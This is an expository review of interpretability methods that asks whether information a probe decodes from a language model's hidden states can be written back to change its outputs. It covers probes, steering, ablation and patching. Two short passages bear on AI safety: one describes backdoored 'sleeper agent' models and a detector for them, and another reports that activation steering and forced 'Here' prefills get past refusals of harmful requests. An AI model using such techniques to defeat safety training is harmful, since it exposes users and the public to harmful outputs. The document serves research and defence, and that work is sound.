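# Readable and usable information in neural networks: can what a probe decodes from hidden states be written back into the output?

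## Readable, expressed and used: the distinctions and the tools

A language model turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer, until the last one determines the output. Researchers can record the intermediate lists and train a small classifier, or probe, to predict something from them, such as a word's part of speech or the right answer to a question. Probes often predict correctly where the model's own output is wrong, and researchers have disagreed for about a decade about what that means. The answer affects whether an experimenter can use what the probe finds to edit the intermediate numbers so that the output matches it.

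### A wrong answer and a right probe

In an invented example, a model reads that Lena put a ticket in the red box and later moved it to the blue box. When asked which box holds the ticket, the model answers "red", but a probe on its hidden states gives "blue".

The model first splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a vector. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, every layer then adds to that vector. An attention module adds information from other tokens, and a second module, the MLP, adds the result of a computation on the token's own vector. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, and the running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the residual stream as a shared channel that each component reads from and writes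 to. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Suppose that "red" gets a logit of 4.1 and "blue" 3.3. Between those two tokens alone, the model puts 69% on "red".

To build the probe, a researcher collects a few thousand other stories of the same form, records the hidden state h at, say, layer 20 on the last token of each question, and labels it with the true box. A linear probe consists of a weight vector w and a constant b, fitted so that w·h + b is positive when the answer is "blue" and negative when it is "red". The model's weights don't change during fitting. On Lena's story, which was not used in the fitting, the score is 2.2, which the logistic function converts to a 90%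 probability of "blue". The vector w is called the readout direction, and the probe's score depends only on how far the hidden state lies along it.

In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, 37 times the chance rate.

### Four claims

Oliver's Notes' *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge* treats a sentence like "the model knew the ticket was in the blue box" as shorthand, true or false only relative to a stated readout. The shorthand also combines four claims that need different evidence.

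Information is *readable*, or decodable, when a stated kind of probe recovers it from hidden states on held-out data. The kind of probe matters because a small neural network can recover a variable at layer 20 that a linear probe cannot recover there. *Conditional probing* (2021) formalizes this by measuring information relative to a probe family, a set of functions from representations to probability distributions over labels.

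Information is *expressed* when the model's own scores or text show it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) measures the gap between readable and expressed information on questions about cause and effect, as probe accuracy minus output accuracy on the same items. Its standard for the probe is stricter than most. The probe's prediction must also flip when a minimal change to the item reverses the correct answer, so that it follows the causal direction rather than the wording.

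The network *uses* the information when it has a causal effect on the output of the unedited model. This can be true even when the output is wrong. Without any trace of the second move, "blue" might have had a logit of 1.0 instead of 3.3. In that case the information raised the logit, but not enough to make "blue" the output. Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction. Harding's 2023 criteria for representation in language models require both that a pattern of activations carry information about a property and that the system use this information to perform a given task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes the criteria less general. The tie to a task is useful here because a model might use the ticket's location when it continues the story but not when it answers a quiz.

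Finally, information is *writable* when an experimenter can edit the hidden state and change the output in the intended way. Some authors do not distinguish this from use. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) calls a quantity causal if an edit along the reading direction changes the answer score by more than comparable control edits do. This is a sound test of writability, but it does not establish use, because an edit can push the network into a state it never reaches by itself, and the output may then change through a pathway that is normally inactive. Writability also depends on the kind of edit. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), hidden states for mere compliance and for factual agreement occupied distinct subspaces, yet adding a single vector could not target one without the other. The paper limits this finding to edits of the residual stream and leaves open that finer edits, such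 as those to individual attention heads, might succeed.

### Steering and write-back

Most editing experiments use steering, which adds the same vector v to every item's hidden state while the model runs. The hidden state h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector may be the probe's w or the difference of means (also called mass-mean), which is the average hidden state of one class minus the average of the other.

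A push towards "blue" would correct the answer to Lena's story but spoil the answer to every story in which the ticket ends up in the red box. If half the stories end each way and the push always works, the model answers "blue" every time and scores 50%. Write-back needs an edit that depends on the item: h becomes h + αsv, where s is +1 if the probe decodes "blue" and −1 if it decodes "red". With a probe that is right 90% of the time and an edit that always works, the model would score 90%, because it would repeat the probe's errors. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can change the output, which write-back requires, but doesn't show whether the output can follow the decoded value in both directions, item by item.

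### How experimenters test the claims

The logit lens reads hidden states without a trained probe. It applies the model's own unembedding to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The pseudonymous author nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, with the caveat that it shows only some of what the hidden states hold. If the lens ranks "blue" first at a middle layer, the information is readable there in the output's format. Failure to find it is weak evidence that the information is absent, because earlier layers may use another format. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for the BLOOM and OPT model families, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. Their tuned lens applies a small trained correction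 to each layer's hidden state before the unembedding.

Ablation tests whether the model uses the information by removing a direction from the hidden state, or a component from the model, and checking whether the output changes. For a direction w of length one, the edit replaces the hidden state h with h − (w·h)w, which removes its projection onto w. If answers about boxes get worse, the model was probably relying on something in that direction. If they do not, the conclusion is weaker, because the same information may survive elsewhere in the hidden state or reach the output by another path, as Barez and colleagues point out. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states this objection in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

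Patching, also called transplant or interchange, replaces hidden states in one run with those from another. One could take the hidden state from a rewording of Lena's story that the model answers correctly, put it into the failed run, and see whether the model answers "blue". Success shows that the transplanted state carries something the later layers can use, and that at least one edit at that place can repair the answer. It does not show that the probe's direction was responsible, because patching replaces the whole state. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), a study of models that take images and text, uses patching to test whether states from a correctly answered input can change the wrong decision. It rightly does not treat good probe scores as a sign that the model had solved the task internally.

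Each of these edits needs a matched random control, which is an edit of the same size along a random direction. In the Lena example, only 0.8 logits separate the two answers, so any large enough disturbance might close the gap. The control can overturn a result, as in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which examined a recurrent network that solves Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes read task variables from the network's states, but ablating the probe directions changed its behaviour about as little as ablating random ones.

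The choice of measurement matters as much as the choice of control. *Reading the Room* (2026) removed a "confusion" direction from a network that predicts how its environment will unfold, and the probe's score dropped more than it did when any of 50 random directions was removed. Such a drop is almost guaranteed when the edit deletes the direction the probe reads. The effects on the network's own behaviour were less consistent. Its routing decisions changed in three of five training runs, and its next-step prediction error did not clearly change in any.

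### Readable against writable

Steering along a probe's direction may or may not control the property that the probe decodes. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had language models write stories and trained probes to predict the type of the next event, such as whether it would change a relationship between characters. The probes did well on both OLMo 3.1 and Gemma 4, two openly available models of about 31 billion parameters, and somewhat better on Gemma. Steering along the probe's direction at high strength raised or lowered the share of such social events in OLMo's stories as intended. It gave no comparable control in Gemma, though that comparison rests on a pilot with 30 stories per condition and one range of settings.

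| | Writable | Not writable |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | A probe finds the box, and an edit moves the answer to whichever box the experimenter picks. OLMo in the study by Jung and colleagues is a case, for steering. | A probe finds the box, and edits do no more than random ones or fail to move the answer as intended. Gemma in the same study fits, at the settings tried. |
| **Not readable** | The story never says where the ticket is. Adding the unembedding's vector for "blue" minus its vector for "red" to the last hidden state still produces "blue". | No probe of the stated kind finds the box and no edit tried moves the answer. The information may be absent, or both tools may be the wrong kind. |

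The lower left cell is easy to overlook. Adding a word's output vector to a model's final hidden state makes the model more likely to produce that word, so a change in the answer isn't evidence that the model already represented the information.

### From thermometers to control tasks

Researchers were training classifiers on word vectors by 2015, and on the hidden states of translation systems a year later. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method and gave a clear rationale for it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a linear probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

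Alain and Bengio explain this by saying that depth changes how convenient the information is, since no layer can hold more information about the image than the layer before it. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file as raw code. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person react in time. Readability in this sense depends on format as well as content. In their tests on a small network for handwritten digits, probes on layers with random, untrained weights cut the error from 8% to 2%, so a good probe score need not reflect anything the network has learned.

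A second worry concerned the probe itself. A flexible enough classifier might work out the answer from raw ingredients in the hidden state, and writing such an answer back would amount to one model dictating to another. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to gauge the risk. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained probes to predict it. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. On hidden states from ELMo, a language model of 2018, the two kinds of probe were nearly tied on real tags and far apart on random ones:

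| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The random tags in the control may be easy to learn, because they depend only on the word and hidden states carry the word's identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem when a method that had done well on the paper's other tests reached 74.48% on random tags, and it questioned whether control accuracy depends only on the probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov instead scored a probe by the length of the code needed to transmit the labels given the hidden states, so memorising labels leads to a worse score.

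Researchers still use control tasks, adapting the labels to whatever shortcut a probe seems likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to tell which states from a chain of reasoning would correct a wrong answer when patched in. States from early in the chain do so more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat the control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

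None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021, in print 2022) made this a standard caution. He observed that early papers switched between words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them, and largely assumed that a model uses what a probe finds. He contrasted two intervention studies. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues edited hidden states with gradients from a probe for grammatical number, and the language model improved on sentences that test number agreement. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed probe-decodable properties, a procedure known as amnesic probing, and found that high probe accuracy did not necessarily go with a large loss in performance. Belinkov reads the two as opposite answers to whether probes find features that models use. They conflict less if writing and use are treated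 as separate claims, because the 2018 experiment wrote information in and the 2021 experiment removed it.

### Monitoring and correction

How much these distinctions matter depends on the purpose, and monitoring requires only readability. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from a direction in the hidden states, the difference of means between a few contrasting prompts unrelated to the trigger. It identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The detector did not depend on whether the model itself used that direction.

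A correction requires writability, and usually write-back. For Lena's ticket, one could skip the model and print the probe's answer. That doesn't work when the answer has to feed into something longer, such as a plan for fetching the ticket, because the later layers then have to use "blue" from the edited hidden state to produce the rest of the output.

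## Why a direction that reads may fail to write

A probe's training data don't show how the output changes when the hidden state is edited, so fitting the probe does not specifically select for a direction that affects the later layers. For small edits, the change in output follows a simple formula that has little in common with the formula for the best linear detector.

### The response to a small edit

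Take one score that the network computes, such as the logit of "blue" minus the logit of "red" in the story of Lena's ticket. With the rest of the run fixed, this score is a function f(h) of the hidden state h. Its gradient g contains one number per coordinate of h, the rate at which f rises as that coordinate increases. Adding α times a direction d gives

f(h + αd) ≈ f(h) + α(g·d).

In Lena's story f(h) is −0.8, because "red" leads by 0.8 logits. If g·d is 0.1, the edit needs α = 8 to make the two answers equally likely. If g·d is zero, a small edit along d does nothing, however well d separates the two classes.

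If d has length one, g·d is proportional to the cosine of the angle between d and g, so it is largest when d points along g. In a hidden state of 1,600 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√1600, or 0.025, with g. A probe direction with a cosine of 0.1 would therefore have about four times the effect of a typical random control, but only a tenth of the effect of an equally large edit along g.

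If we ignore normalisation, f is linear at the last hidden state, and g is the unembedding's vector for "blue" minus its vector for "red" for every story. At an earlier layer, g depends on all the attention and MLP modules that follow, so it differs from one story to the next. Anyone with access to the weights can compute g with one backward pass.

### What goes into the best detector

Suppose that the hidden states for "red" and "blue" form two Gaussian clouds with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates vary together within a class. The best classifier compares the density of the two clouds at h. The logarithm of the ratio is

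½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀) − ½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁).

The terms that are quadratic in h cancel, because both clouds have the same Σ. What remains is w·h + b, with

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis. Given enough data of this form, logistic regression finds the same direction.

The formula for w multiplies the difference of means by Σ⁻¹, so the detector's weight along each principal axis of the clouds is the difference between the means divided by the variance. A direction in which the classes barely differ can therefore dominate w if it has very little noise, which is why Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, recommend a penalty on large weights. The formula doesn't include the gradient g, so replacing every weight in the later layers would change g completely without changing w.

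Brain researchers encountered this problem before interpretability researchers did. They train classifiers on recordings from many sensors and then want to know where in the brain the signal is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that researchers can't determine this from the classifier's weights. In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1), and half the weight falls on a sensor that carries no signal. In another example, the class means differ only in the first channel, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first because the noise in the two channels is correlated.

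Haufe and colleagues therefore separate a filter, which extracts a signal, from a pattern, which gives the signal's strength in each channel. For a single linear probe with weights w, the pattern is proportional to Σₓw, the covariance of each channel with the probe's score, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the data. Converting the best detector for two Gaussian classes in this way gives the direction of μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the class means. The filter and pattern point the same way if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rarely true of real recordings.

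In their simulations, which used 100 datasets with 64 channels, the weights of an unregularised logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising the weights raised the correlation to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. After conversion, it was between 0.96 and 0.99 for all the classifiers.

This is a reason to write along the difference of means rather than along the probe, since hidden states move that way on average when the answer changes. The edit may still fail, because a pattern describes where the information is, and the later layers may not use it there. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about optogenetics, which controls neurons with light. An experimenter who sets the brain activity and observes behaviour needs a model of how behaviour depends on that activity. In a neural network, g provides that model for small edits.

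### An example with two coordinates

Adding an output turns the two sensors into a small network. Let s be the correct answer, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let n be standard normal noise. The hidden state is (s + n, n), and the network outputs the sign of the sum of its coordinates, s + 2n. This output is correct unless n has the opposite sign to s and is larger than 0.5 in absolute value, so the network's accuracy is Φ(0.5) ≈ 69%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

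If a hidden state has the coordinates s + n and n, and the output is their sum, a probe with the weights (1, −1) recovers s exactly, because (s + n) − n = s. The gradient of the output is (1, 1), and its dot product with the probe's direction is 1 − 1 = 0. Adding any multiple of (1, −1) to the hidden state therefore doesn't change the output, because it raises one coordinate by as much as it lowers the other.

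Ablation has no effect either. Removing the probe's direction turns the state into (n + s/2, n + s/2), whose sum is still s + 2n. Yet the network uses s, since it would score only 50% without s.

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along (1, 0), a direction in which the gradient is not zero. Adding a constant +3 in that direction changes the sum to s + 2n + 3. The network is then right on 98% of the items with s = +1 but on only 16% of those with s = −1, and its overall accuracy falls to 57%. Write-back instead adds 3 times the decoded s, so the sum becomes 4s + 2n and the accuracy rises to Φ(2) ≈ 98%.

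| Edit to the hidden state | Sum of coordinates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | s + 2n | 69% |
| Add any multiple of (1, −1) | s + 2n | 69% |
| Remove the component along (1, −1) | s + 2n | 69% |
| Add 3 along (1, 0) | s + 2n + 3 | 57% |
| Add 3 times the decoded s along (1, 0) | 4s + 2n | 98% |
| Add 3 times the decoded s along (0, 1) | 4s + 2n | 98% |

The coordinate in the last row contains no information about s, but writing to it works just as well because the gradient is the same for both coordinates.

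Accuracy rises from 69% to 98% because the probe supplies the answer and the network passes it on. The network only adds its coordinates, while the probe has learned from labelled examples to subtract them. The rise therefore doesn't show the network expressing information it already had. The network would pass on anything else too. If the experimenter instead decodes the sign of the noise from the second coordinate and adds 3 times that sign along (1, 0), the output matches the sign of the noise on every item and is right about s half the time.

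An effect of exactly zero is special to this example, but the problem is more general. If the noise in the two coordinates had equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the best detector would point along (1, −0.9). An edit in that direction would have about 7% of the effect of an edit of the same length along (1, 0).

### Recorded states don't determine the effect of an edit

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, in general, no statistic computed from the recordings used to train a probe can predict what an edit does. For example, suppose a coordinate is zero on every recorded prompt, and two networks are identical except that one ignores this coordinate and the other multiplies it by a thousand. Both produce the same hidden states and outputs on those prompts, so every probe, correlation or difference of means is the same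 for both. Yet editing the coordinate has no effect in the first network and a large effect in the second.

Even within the range of recorded states, a probe can give the wrong effect for an edit when coordinates are correlated. In a second example from Guo and colleagues, the hidden state is (X, X) and the output is the second coordinate. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly with a slope of 1, which suggests that raising the first coordinate by 1 would raise the output by 1. In fact, this edit doesn't change the output, because it leaves the second coordinate unchanged.

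They then measured the discrepancy in four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. They took the directions from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions out of thousands. For each direction, they fitted a probe that predicts the model's log-probability of the answer from how far the last token's hidden state lies along that direction. They compared the probe's slope with the average of g·d, the effect predicted by the gradient. The median predicted effect was between 2.8% and 4.6% of the probe's slope. In small steering experiments, the gradient's prediction was almost exactly right.

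When Guo and colleagues removed a single feature, the gradient also predicted the sign of the change correctly in 91–97% of the cases with any effect, compared with 17–35% for the probe. This comparison is somewhat biased against the probe, because it read only the last token and many of the features were active only on earlier tokens. In those cases the probe predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

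### When reading and writing directions agree

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give a theory of when the direction that reads a concept from a model's last hidden state determines the direction that writes it. They study concepts that can be changed in isolation, such as male to female or English to French. If λ is the last hidden state and γ(y) is the unembedding's vector for the word y, then the logit of y is λ·γ(y), and the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")). If the differences for all such word pairs point the same way, that common direction, called γ_W for a concept W, can be used to read the concept from the hidden state.

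A direction used for writing must also leave other concepts unchanged. Adding γ_W would raise the odds of "queen" over "king", but it could also shift the odds of "roi" over "king", because the directions for gender and language need not be at right angles. The vector λ_W added to edit W therefore needs λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every concept Z that can vary independently of W. Park and colleagues prove that adding such a vector changes the probability of the target concept without changing the probabilities of the others.

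A suitable inner product relates the reading direction to the writing direction. Suppose a positive definite matrix M satisfies γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0 for every pair of concepts W and Z that can vary independently of each other. Then Mγ_W meets both conditions for a clean edit, so multiplying the reading direction γ_W by M gives the writing direction. Park and colleagues call the inner product defined by M a causal inner product.

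There is no special reason to choose the ordinary dot product as that inner product. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every last hidden state by the inverse transpose of A, the angles between concepts can change, but the output probabilities stay the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

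Park and colleagues estimate M as the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. They assume that concepts that can vary freely are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. For instance, you can infer little from a word being French about whether it refers to a woman. The assumption leaves one free number per dimension, which they set to 1 because they have no principle for choosing it.

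Park and colleagues found that 26 of the 27 concepts they tried in LLaMA-2 7B had a roughly consistent direction among the unembedding vectors. Adding the converted direction for male to female after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and barely changed the odds of "King" over "king". The geometric evidence is less secure. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under their inner product, but the post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where it should not.

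The theory doesn't cover cases where the probe is right but the model's output is wrong. Its reading direction recovers the model's own prediction. In the two-coordinate example, that direction would be (1, 1), which is right 69% of the time, rather than the probe's (1, −1). For Lena's story, it would give "red". Park and colleagues also leave the intermediate layers, where most probing takes place, to future work.

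### Where the answer gets lost

A right probe and a wrong output suggest that information disappears on the way out of the network. It may not. Let Z be the correct answer, R the last hidden state, S the logits of the candidate answers and Ẑ the candidate with the highest logit. The conditional entropy H(Z|R) is the uncertainty about Z, in bits, that remains on average for an ideal decoder that sees R. Because the network computes S from R alone, and Ẑ from S alone, neither step can add information about Z. This is the data-processing inequality:

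H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z|Ẑ).

Comparing a probe on R with the model's answer compares only the two ends of this chain, and information can be lost at either step. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example in which all of the loss occurs at the last step, from logits to answer. The label Z is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the hidden state is Z itself, and the two logits are 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is −2 or −1, always below the first, so the model always picks class zero. A probe on the hidden state is right on every one of the model's errors. A decoder given only the logits does equally well, since −2 means class zero and −1 means class one. The entropy of Z is therefore 0 bits given the hidden state, 0 bits given the logits, and 1 bit given the answer.

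In the two-coordinate network, where the score is the sum s + 2n, they are 0, 0.84 and 0.89 bits. Nearly all the loss happens when the network adds its coordinates.

The two failures need different repairs. In the example from Ravulapalli and Chadha, adding 1.5 to the second logit makes every answer right, and a constant steering vector can do that without a probe. In the two-coordinate network, no adjustment of the score helps, because its sign already gives the best guess possible from the score. Only an edit that adds information from each item's hidden state can do better. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to compare the probe with a second decoder trained on the logits, rather than with the model's top answer.

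Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with public training checkpoints. Each prompt paired six entities with six tasks and then asked for the task of one entity. On the 193 test items that the fully trained model got wrong, a decoder on the last hidden state was right 14.0% of the time, and a decoder on the logits was right 18.1% of the time. They found no advantage for the hidden state, but the test was weak. The decoders had 20 training examples per class and were tested on a new prompt template, and neither was clearly more accurate than guessing among the six tasks, which would be right 17% of the time.

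At earlier layers, the chain required for the inequality holds only if R includes the states of all the tokens on which the answer depends. The state of one token at layer 20 does not determine the logits, because attention in later layers can bring in information from other tokens.

### Larger edits

The first-order formula fails once an edit is large enough for g to change along the way. When Guo and colleagues pushed as far as a feature's largest observed activation, the gradient still predicted the sign of the effect correctly almost every time. At five times that distance, the measured effect per unit of push differed from the prediction by more than half for most features.

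Normalisation is one cause. In most transformers, each attention and MLP module reads a copy of the hidden state that the network has first rescaled to a standard size. An added vector therefore shrinks everything else in the copy. If the vector is at right angles to the original state and equally long, the modules receive all the other information 29% weaker. If it is ten times as long, they receive it 90% weaker. A long enough vector weakens the other information so much that the model gives much the same output for any input. Adding a vector that points in the same direction as the hidden state does almost nothing, because the rescaling undoes it.

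Later layers can also cancel part of an edit. If each of ten layers subtracted 20% of what remained of the added vector, about 11% would reach the output. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured how much of an added direction survives in a 12-layer model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end, while one added in the last third of the network kept up to eight tenths. An edit can still have an effect when little of its direction survives, since the layers may have turned it into something else that the output depends on. For a small edit, g already accounts for all of this, but to find the effect of a large one, the experimenter has to run the model.

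### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost always takes a network to hidden states that no prompt could produce. Prompts are finite strings of tokens, so they produce only a countable set of hidden states in a continuous space, and a randomly chosen point is almost surely not in that set. But researchers usually compute steering vectors from the model's own hidden states rather than choosing them at random, so a steered state might in principle match one that a prompt produces.

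To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered state from one prompt and an ordinary state from another as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. They construct one setting of the weights for which the distance is not zero, so the probability of a collision is zero for weights drawn at random. The proof covers difference-of-means vectors computed from at least two prompts per class. Someone could still choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the two runs would almost surely diverge at the next.

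The assumptions are fairly mild, except for the last:

- The MLP modules use a smooth activation function such as GELU or tanh.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training takes finitely many gradient steps.
- The experimenter adds the vector at every token position.
- A match means exact equality of real numbers.

The theorem is about exact equality between states, so it doesn't cover near matches or the rounding in real hardware. Adding a vector a billionth the size of the hidden state would also produce a state that no prompt produces exactly, yet nobody would expect it to disturb the model. The theorem therefore can't distinguish edits that break the network's normal processing from edits that leave it intact.

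In three models of up to about a billion parameters, Mishra and colleagues searched token by token for a prompt that would reproduce a given set of hidden states. The search recovered the original prompt from ordinary states. With steered states, it failed at the first token every time, and the nearest match was usually the original prompt. Steering had moved the states away from those the original prompt produces without bringing them close to those of any other prompt.

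Even if no prompt can produce a steered hidden state, a prompt may still produce the same output. Steering raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's compliance with a set of harmful requests from 4% to 99%, and forcing its reply to begin with the word "Here" raised it to 93%. A version of the model with extra safety training complied with none of the requests when its reply was forced to begin this way, but with 91% under steering. Steering can therefore reveal behaviour that an ordinary user could also trigger, or behaviour that this simple attack cannot trigger.

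In the two-coordinate network, the natural states lie on two lines, where the coordinates differ by exactly +1 or −1. Adding 3s along (1, 0) makes them differ by 4, which never happens otherwise. The output there depends only on the sum, so this does no harm, but in a larger network another component might depend on the difference. Adding 1.5s to both coordinates instead avoids this risk. It gives the same sum, 4s + 2n, and the same 98%, and each edited state is one the network could have produced with different noise. Because this edit changes only the noise, the probe's score stays the same.

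## Probe accuracy against the model's own answers

Write-back is useful only if hidden states contain correct answers that the output does not already give. To test this, researchers score the same items with a probe and from the model's output. The comparison depends heavily on how they score the output, because a model that gives a wrong answer may have ranked the right one a close second, or may label it correct when asked to check it.

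### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid judging a model by a single answer. For each question, they take a set of candidate answers, some correct and some wrong but plausible, and a scoring function S that gives every candidate a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct candidate scores higher:

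K = (pairs with S(correct) > S(wrong)) / (all pairs).

A random score gives a K of about 0.5, and a K of 1 means every correct candidate scores higher than every wrong one. K depends on S, so the same model can have a high K under one score and a low K under another.

An external score may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score may also use hidden states. *Inside-Out* defines a model as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores: the probability of generating the candidate, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model labels the candidate correct when prompted with both the question and the candidate. Their internal score is the output of a linear probe on a hidden state computed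 from the question and the candidate.

One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", put to Gemma 2 9B. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
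| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

K measures only the order of the probe's scores, and the probe orders all eight pairs correctly. But the scores are low. The probe gives "Volvo" an 8% probability of being correct, so a researcher who used it as a yes/no classifier with a 50% cutoff would reject both right answers.

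### Results for three models

Gekhman and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because lucky guesses are rare. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the reference answer if it was missing, and used a fourth model to mark each answer as correct or wrong. The fourth model was more than 99% accurate on 1,080 hand-labelled examples.

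In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe gave a higher average K than any external score. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best external score (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

P(True) was the best external score in every combination, which is why Llama's gap is so small. The gap would be considerably larger if it were measured against the probability of generating the answer. Much of what Llama fails to produce can therefore be obtained by proposing the answer and asking Llama whether it is right.

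The 40% gap is neither an upper nor a lower bound on hidden knowledge, because a better probe would widen it and a better way of questioning the model would narrow it. The definition requires a comparison with every possible external score, but the 40% figure is based on only three.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. Some of these cases must be luck, since a random score would rank the reference answer above n distinct wrong candidates with probability 1/(n + 1), which is not negligible when n is small.

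A preference for likely answers can't explain the result. The probe could have learned that preference from its training data, where the correct answers were the models' own top choices and the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely text more common. But a probe that relied only on likelihood would have put an answer that never appeared among the samples near the bottom of its ranking. Letting the probe choose among the samples has so far brought only a modest practical gain, raising average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%.

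### What the labels teach the probe

The probe learns from labelled examples that the model doesn't use when it answers, so some of the gap might come from the labels. To keep the labels from supplying the facts, Gekhman and colleagues excluded test questions from the 2,000 training questions. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Halving the training set barely changed the probe's performance. The information the probe used to connect the B58 with Volvo Buses must therefore have come from the model.

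Training on labels can also improve how a probe weights the information it decodes. Using rankings helps here because K depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibrating P(True) with the same labels without reordering the scores would leave K unchanged. A classifier trained on all the output probabilities could do better than P(True) and would be the fairest comparison for the probe.

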